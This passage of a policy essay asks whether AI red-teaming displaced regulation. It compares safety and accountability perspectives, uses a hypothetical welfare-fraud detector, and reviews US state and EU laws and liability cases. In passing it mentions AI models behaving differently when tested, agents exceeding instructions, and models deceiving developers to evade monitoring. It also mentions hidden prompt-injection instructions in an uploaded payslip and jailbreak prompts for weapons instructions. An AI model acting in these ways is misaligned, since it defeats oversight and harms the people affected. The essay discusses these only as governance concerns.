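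Kapoor and Narayanan mostly agree with the practitioners about what caused the incident, but they do not think existing security methods will be enough for more capable agents. They also want AI companies to be liable for what their agents do, and they demand this more explicitly than most of the 2023 critics of red-teaming did.

The two researchers admit that they had paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and evaluate models. Barnett and Thiergart had warned in 2024 that training a powerful misaligned model and using it internally could be dangerous. A test shortly before release would come too late to prevent such harm. Singh and colleagues also wanted scrutiny to start before a product is finished, but their reason was that by then the public has lost its chance to influence what a company builds.

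### How far the groups agree

Both groups want outsiders to have access, but to different things. Barnett and Thiergart want auditors to have the same access to a model as its developer, including permission to retrain it and access to versions without safety training. Someone investigating a hiring tool may have little use for that, but needs the employer's hiring records. A law that gave outsiders access only to models would help METR far more than it would help a rejected applicant.

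The groups also look for different kinds of expertise. In its October announcement about independent evaluators, Anthropic asked for people who understand frontier models and how evaluations can go wrong. That expertise suits the task of detecting a model that behaves differently when tested, but a benefits adviser who has never seen a model's internal reasoning may know which claimants lack the documents an automated system requires. Friedler and colleagues would want that adviser involved, and Anthropic's criteria give no obvious reason to invite one.

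Cotra argues for publishing as much of the evidence behind an evaluator's conclusions as possible. She thinks this would let outside scientists, who have less to gain than company employees from developing AI quickly, help set standards. It would also make it harder for a company to get away with hiring an overly friendly evaluator. Accountability scholars make a very similar case for disclosure, although Cotra's subject is the risk of losing control of AI.

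Safety researchers have more reason than accountability scholars to make exceptions to disclosure. A description of how a hiring tool disadvantages carers would help applicants and their lawyers, and it is hard to see how anyone could misuse it. But publishing a prompt that reliably extracts instructions for a biological weapon could cause harm before the developer fixes the flaw. The two groups could agree on a rule that made disclosure the default and required a specific reason for withholding a finding.

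They also agree that someone should decide in advance what a bad result will lead to. Barnett and Thiergart propose "red lines," results that would require a developer to stop until it could make a better case for safety. They warn that once a result crosses a line, commercial and political pressure will favor a quick, incomplete fix. Other safety researchers have argued that a test is hardly worth designing unless someone knows what action it should trigger. Friedler and colleagues likewise wanted companies to commit staff, money and plans for repair before an exercise started.

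The consequences that safety researchers and accountability scholars have in mind would protect different people. A halt to development could prevent a disaster, but it would not help someone who had already lost a job or a benefit. Compensation would help that person but could not undo a catastrophe. A government that wanted to satisfy both groups would have to legislate for both kinds of consequence.

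Safety researchers and accountability scholars also both fear false reassurance. Barnett and Thiergart urge policymakers to avoid "a false sense of security" and to require safety measures besides evaluations. The phrase would fit easily into Feffer and colleagues' work on security theater. This agreement is useful evidence that red-teaming is insufficient, because the two groups have quite different priorities and reached the same conclusion by different reasoning. It is much weaker evidence that red-teaming displaces regulation, since a test can falsely reassure people without preventing any law.

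Some of the agreement comes from people who work in both fields. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, a 2024 paper that Barnett and Thiergart cite, appeared at the ACM Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, which publishes much accountability research. Hobbhahn of Apollo was a co-author, as was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, who warned with Fazelpour the same year that red-teaming could become a rubber stamp. Kapoor helped lead the safe harbor proposal before he and Narayanan wrote about rogue agents. The labels "accountability scholar" and "safety researcher" describe the main subject of a piece of work more reliably than they describe its author.

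In its comments to NIST on the 2023 executive order, Apollo Research wrote that it red-teamed the large models the order covered. It asked for clear guidance and standards, partly to help small businesses compete. Safety researchers who doubted the tests still ran them and wanted governments to set rules for them.

### From a weapons test to a welfare office

Suppose a new model passes a safety test in which experts spend weeks trying, and failing, to get useful help with biological weapons. A company then builds the model into a product for detecting fraud in welfare claims, and a county buys the product.

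The county receives 20,000 claims a year. The product marks 1,000 of them as suspicious, and the county stops payment on those claims until a caseworker reviews them. In 600 of the 1,000 cases, the claimant was honest. People whose hours and pay change from month to month file 5,000 of the 20,000 claims, and 400 of the 600 mistakes involve their claims. The county wrongly stops payment on 8% of their claims, compared with about 1.3% of everyone else's.

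The weapons test was sound and may have been excellent, but it measured something unrelated to irregular pay, so a better one would not have prevented any of the 600 mistakes.

A safety researcher would still ask of the weapons result whether the testers could use a version of the model without safeguards or retrain it, and whether they had shown that they could find this kind of ability in a model known to have it. The company that built the welfare product may also have retrained the model afterwards, in which case the county could be using a version nobody tested. Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. According to the blog post on Anthropic's August report, Anthropic had disclosed an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous content, which was part of its protection against chemical and biological misuse.

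Most of these questions concern other people who use the same model, since a fraud detector in a county office is unlikely to help someone make a weapon. The safety researcher would become more interested in the office if the county let the model act as an agent, changing records and stopping payments by itself. They would then ask whether the model might exceed its instructions, and whether it had behaved well in testing only because it recognized the test.

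A security practitioner would start with the office, asking whether a claimant could hide instructions to the model in an uploaded payslip and whether the software company's staff can read the county's files. They would also ask whether a caseworker with three minutes for each suspended claim is really checking the model's decisions. A red team of the older kind could also assume that the program had already failed and work back to the likely causes, which might include that nobody in the office has authority to switch the product off.

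Before the purchase, accountability scholars would ask whether the county needed the product and whether claimants had any say. They would want records of mistakes for each group, notice to each person whose payment stopped, and a quick way to appeal. They would also ask who repays a family that missed its rent because of a mistake. The county might blame the company that sold the product, and that company might blame the model's developer, who could truthfully reply that the model had passed every test it was given.

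Even if engineers halved the number of mistakes, 300 honest people would still lose their payments while they waited for a caseworker. The county could prevent this by continuing to pay each claimant until someone had reviewed the case. It would lose some money to fraud, and whether to accept that loss is a decision about who should bear the risk of error. The county can't settle that by evaluating the model, and the people left waiting for their money have the strongest claim to be heard before it decides.

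## Whether red-teaming displaced regulation, judged by the laws passed

In October 2023, the claim that red-teaming was displacing other forms of governance was mostly a prediction. By late 2026, enough laws had passed to test it. If displacement had been complete, lawmakers would have passed no laws, or only laws that required companies to test their models and do nothing else. Partial displacement is harder to detect, because lawmakers would still have passed other requirements, but weaker ones than they might have otherwise.

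### What happened to the 2023 order

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on January 20, 2025, the day he returned to office (White House, *House Document 119-28*, 2025). The order he used, *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (Federal Register, 2025), also canceled other Biden policies.

Revoking the executive order ended the duty to report red-team results, along with the order's sections on civil rights and consumer protection. If officials had thought testing was an adequate substitute for other rules, they would have had a reason to keep the reporting duty and drop the rest. They dropped both, so the change of administration explains the loss better than the theory that red-teaming displaced other rules.

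Some testing depended on separate agreements. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the government's AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. NIST said this work built on the order and the companies' 2023 commitments. Revoking the order did not by itself cancel the agreements, but they were voluntary, and NIST announced no penalties or public reporting duties with them.

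Gillespie and colleagues noted the revocation and predicted that red-teaming would "certainly appear" in later efforts at regulation or self-regulation. The prediction has been only partly right for legislation. The European Union requires adversarial testing, but none of the three American states that have passed laws on the most advanced models imposes a duty called red-teaming.

| Measure | Place of testing | Disclosure | Outside audit | Maximum penalty | Right of injured people to sue under it | Status in December 2026 |
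|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | One duty among several: report red-team results | To the government | None | None stated in the order | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | One duty among several: adversarial testing | Incident reports to regulators | None in the article; outside evaluation under a voluntary code, with exemptions | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None | Applies since August 2025 |
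| California SB 53 | No separate duty; developers assess risks under their own plans | Public plans and risk summaries | None | $1 million per violation | None provided; employees can sue over retaliation | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California | None | $1 million, then $3 million | Expressly excluded | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | As in California, plus a redacted audit report | Annual, from 2028 | $1 million, then $3 million | Expressly excluded | Takes effect January 1, 2027; plans and audits due from 2028 |

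All five laws impose duties other than testing, so red-teaming did not completely displace regulation. The details of the laws matter more for the weaker claim that red-teaming made them less demanding.

### Europe's duty to test

Article 55 of the EU AI Act contains the clearest legal duty to red-team. It applies to general-purpose models with "systemic risk," meaning a risk from the most capable models that could spread widely and affect health, safety, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Since August 2, 2025, companies that provide such models have had to evaluate them, including by conducting and documenting adversarial tests. They must also reduce the risks they find and report serious incidents.

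The Act leaves companies considerable control over the tests. A recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55* allows internal or independent external testing "as appropriate." The accompanying Code of Practice, which the European Commission released in July 2025, is stricter about who does the testing. CSET describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act, but a company that does not follow it must show the Commission another adequate way to comply.

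Signatories to the Code must have independent outsiders evaluate their models, but the encyclopedia entry *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists two exemptions. A company is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies, or that it could not appoint a qualified evaluator. The second could weaken the rule, since a company is less likely to find an evaluator if it makes little effort to look.

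The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) specifies four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signatories must also consider whether their models create other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. The code is broader than the American state laws, but it still gives discrimination less attention than weapons.

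European penalties can also be much larger. Under the Act (AGORA, *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689*, 2024), a provider with €10 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €300 million. In New York or Illinois, the penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, whatever the company's size.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, two years before the White House took up red-teaming. The proposal already dealt with many of the critics' concerns by setting requirements for AI used in sensitive areas such as hiring, and legislators later added adversarial testing. The two sets of requirements are separate, so a safety test of a general-purpose model does not excuse the provider of a hiring tool from the rules that apply to hiring.

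The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) to simplify its implementation. The amendment came from a Commission proposal to postpone the rules for high-risk systems, which include hiring tools. The Commission's main argument for delay was that the technical standards companies needed were late. The amendment is a setback for the kind of regulation the critics wanted, but its cause was mostly administrative.

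### How California and New York made company practice into law

California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 put their heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and a model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Biden's order, since revoked, had used the same computing threshold.

Each law requires these developers to write, publish and follow a safety plan, called a "frontier AI framework." The plan must describe how the developer checks for dangerous abilities, reduces the risks and uses outside evaluators. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved.

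Developers decide most of what goes into these plans. Suppose one company promises six weeks of outside red-teaming before each release, and another promises to use outside testers "when useful." Both then hire testers for four weeks. The first company has broken its plan and could face a penalty, while the second has probably complied. The laws therefore give companies a reason to promise less, although a vague plan may embarrass a company whose rivals publish detailed ones.

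Legislators in California and New York took the idea of a safety plan from the companies and treated the companies' voluntary measures as a reason to legislate. In the findings at the start of SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) reproduces, California's legislators wrote that the major developers had already adopted such plans voluntarily, but that the companies' reporting was not consistent or sufficient. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* contains almost the same finding.

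This could still be a subtle form of displacement, because a legislature that starts with what companies already do may require little more. But the legislators copied the companies' safety plans, and red-teaming is only one method that a plan might include. The evidence that voluntary practice in general shaped the laws is therefore stronger than the evidence that red-teaming did.

All three laws also define harm narrowly. A "catastrophic risk" must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped to create a weapon of mass destruction, escaped control, or carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight. The harm to the 600 honest claimants in the earlier welfare example would fall well outside this definition, even if the county had wrongly stopped payments to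 600,000 people.

A red team's discovery may not trigger an incident report either. Under each law, critical safety incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, but not deception during a test designed to bring it out. This exclusion makes sense, because a company that tested thoroughly would otherwise have to file more incident reports than one that barely tested. But it means officials may learn about such a result only through the company's own risk summary.

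### The stronger bills that failed or shrank

California's SB 1047 is the best American candidate for a stronger law that red-teaming might have displaced. The legislature passed the bill, a stricter predecessor of SB 53, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (Goodwin, *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk*, 2025).

An analysis for the California State Assembly called SB 53 "much narrower than its predecessor" and its approach "very light-touch." Legislators weakened the bill further before it passed. Amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and exempted risk assessments of internally used models from public disclosure, according to a later analysis for the California Legislature.

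But SB 1047 was also stricter about testing. According to Tech Policy Press' *California Signed a Landmark AI Safety Law*, its first version would have required developers to test their most powerful models before release and determine that they lacked hazardous capabilities. California therefore ended up with a weaker testing duty as well as weaker enforcement. If testing had been replacing other regulation, the testing duty would probably have survived.

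Newsom's veto message gives the displacement claim a little support, because he mentioned that the federal AI Safety Institute was already developing guidance on national security risks. But he mainly objected that the bill singled out the largest models whether or not anyone used them in risky settings, which he thought could give the public a false sense of security. He did not argue that companies' red-teaming made a law unnecessary, and he signed SB 53 a year later.

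New York also scaled back its law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her objection that the original would impose broad obligations "without adequate specificity." Andrews's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill* reports that the final text eased the requirements on developers after pressure from the technology industry.

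Both explanations could be true, because a lobbyist can point to a real drafting problem. Lobbyists could also have told the governor's staff that companies already tested their models, in which case red-teaming would have contributed to the result. The public explanations do not show whether anyone made that argument or whether it persuaded her.

### Illinois adds an audit

Neither California nor New York requires an outside audit. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* notes that advocates pushed unsuccessfully for audits in both states. Illinois then adopted them in a law that Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. It is the first state law to require independent safety audits of the largest AI developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026).

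The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires each large developer to hire an independent auditor every year, beginning in 2028. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer cannot make payment depend on the result. The auditor gets access to the material it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, but the developer can require it to read the documents on site and can restrict note-taking. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

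This law meets several of the conditions that Raji and colleagues proposed for audits, but not all of them. The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and no public body has to accredit auditors.

The auditor's main job is to determine whether the developer has complied with the law and to assess the developer's internal controls, not to test the model. If a developer's plan calls for 500 test prompts about biological weapons, the auditor can check that the developer ran them and acted on the results as promised. The law does not require the auditor to decide whether 500 prompts were enough or to write a better set. It also does not require anyone to check for discrimination.

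Even with these limits, the law is hard to reconcile with the strong claim that red-teaming displaced regulation. Illinois legislators still required an audit after three years of publicity about red-teaming. AI companies backed the bill, which passed 110–0 in the House and 52–5 in the Senate, according to Governing's *Illinois Moves to Become the First State to Mandate AI Safety Audits* (2026). The companies may have accepted outside scrutiny, or they may have expected the audits to be a small burden.

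My Rewind 93.5's *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill* reports that amendments on auditors' qualifications, the content of audits and the protection of proprietary information responded to concerns from Senate Republicans, the group Secure AI, Anthropic and the state's emergency agency. Legislators also delayed the start from 2027 to 2028 and made clear that the bill did not let private citizens sue.

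### Whether Congress will override the states

Federal law can preempt, or override, state law, and SB 53 expressly gives way if that happens. The civic website Addicting Info's *Who gets to regulate AI?* reported on October 26, 2026, that there was still no comprehensive federal AI law. President Trump had warned states not to regulate AI, but ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) found that states were increasingly doing so six months later.

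The most relevant federal proposal is a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. It would stop states from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. In exchange, large developers would have to address and disclose catastrophic risks.

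The draft would also have the federal government license and oversee the organizations that audit large developers (DLA Piper, 2026). Developers could then choose only government-approved auditors, which would remedy one weakness of the Illinois law. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the plan did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September, members of Congress had introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*).

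The draft could suspend much of the state legislation if Congress passed it, but it would impose other legal duties instead, including audits. A law that removed the state requirements and relied on companies' voluntary tests would be much better evidence that red-teaming had displaced regulation.

### Liability for harm

The critics' most basic complaint was that testing gives nothing to people who have already been harmed. The new laws have changed this very little. In each of the three states, only the attorney general can seek the main penalties, and the money does not go to victims.

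New York and Illinois expressly rule out private lawsuits over violations. California's SB 53 has no such statement, Wilson Sonsini notes, but it authorizes private suits only by employees whose company retaliates against them for reporting a danger. A person injured by that danger would have to rely on other law.

All three statutes leave other rights and remedies in place, so victims can still bring ordinary claims such as negligence. New York's statute also preserves a developer's right to argue that someone else was responsible. In the welfare example, the developer could blame the software company or the county, which it probably would have done even without this provision.

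Europe came closer to creating a remedy designed for AI. In September 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the harm. The Commission said the rules would help people who suffered discrimination in hiring that involved AI. They would have helped the rejected applicant, who cannot easily find out how the tool reached its decision.

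The Commission announced in its 2025 work program that it would withdraw the proposal. This is the clearest case of an abandoned proposal that the critics would have welcomed, but the Commission's stated reason was that it saw no foreseeable agreement, and it did not present adversarial testing as a replacement. The AI Act's testing duty may have made some governments feel that they had regulated AI enough, but any other part of the Act could have had the same effect.

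A revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, partly fills the gap. It covers software, including AI, and applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. People can claim for death, injury, property damage and some loss of data. Discrimination alone does not qualify, so the directive would not help the applicant.

In the United States, people have used existing law to sue over chatbots. In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, alleging that its chatbot had contributed to her 14-year-old son's death by suicide. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed most of her claims to proceed, including claims that the app was a defective product. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether the company had taken enough care.

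In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide sued OpenAI in California. In the case, *Raine v. OpenAI*, they alleged that the company had rushed its safety testing of GPT-4o and that its chief executive had overruled staff who wanted more time for red-teaming. The allegations show that inadequate testing can be part of the case against a developer.

A developer could use the same kind of evidence in its defense, arguing that months of red-teaming showed reasonable care. The strength of that defense should depend on what the testers looked for. A thousand attempts to obtain weapons instructions would be weak evidence of how a chatbot responds to a distressed teenager over several months, and most of the researchers whom Alvarado Garcia and colleagues interviewed tested only single exchanges. The records could also hurt a developer that released the model after its testers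 had found the problem.

Court decisions could therefore cause displacement that would not show up in the statutes. If judges treated any large red-teaming program as proof of care, companies could use testing to avoid paying for harms they had never tested for. Liability would give companies a reason to test for more harms if judges instead asked whether the tests matched the harm in question.

### How far the laws can settle the question

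The laws are consistent with the critics' account. The state laws focus on catastrophes, as the 2023 reporting rule did, and none of the five measures gives injured people a new claim for compensation. But both features have several other plausible causes.

The technology industry lobbied for weaker duties, and the new administration opposed much state regulation. Some policymakers also feared that detailed rules would slow innovation or quickly become outdated. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) defends mandatory transparency as the right starting point because AI changes faster than prescriptive rules can be updated. Someone who accepts that argument might prefer SB 53 to a stricter law without having an opinion about red-teaming.

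Safety researchers' influence could explain the focus on catastrophe just as well. A legislator who worried mainly about engineered pandemics would probably have written a narrow law without any public red-teaming event. Not every state shared that focus, and red-teaming did not keep discrimination off Colorado's agenda. In May 2024, less than a year after the White House announced the companies' commitments, Colorado passed a law to prevent AI systems from discriminating in decisions such as hiring. The legislature later postponed the law, which then became the subject of litigation.

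The three frontier laws are also closer to a single observation than to three, because New York and Illinois borrowed most of their definitions and duties from California. Europe is a separate case, but it differs from the United States in its legal traditions, its politics and when it began to legislate.

To isolate the effect of red-teaming, we would need to compare these governments with a similar one that faced the same companies and pressures but had heard much less about red-teaming. None of these five measures provides that comparison, because all the governments involved were dealing with the same few developers after those developers had begun to publicize their tests. The comparison would also have to include bills that nobody wrote. If a legislator in 2023 decided that red-teaming made a liability bill unnecessary, that decision would have left no vote, veto or amendment to find.
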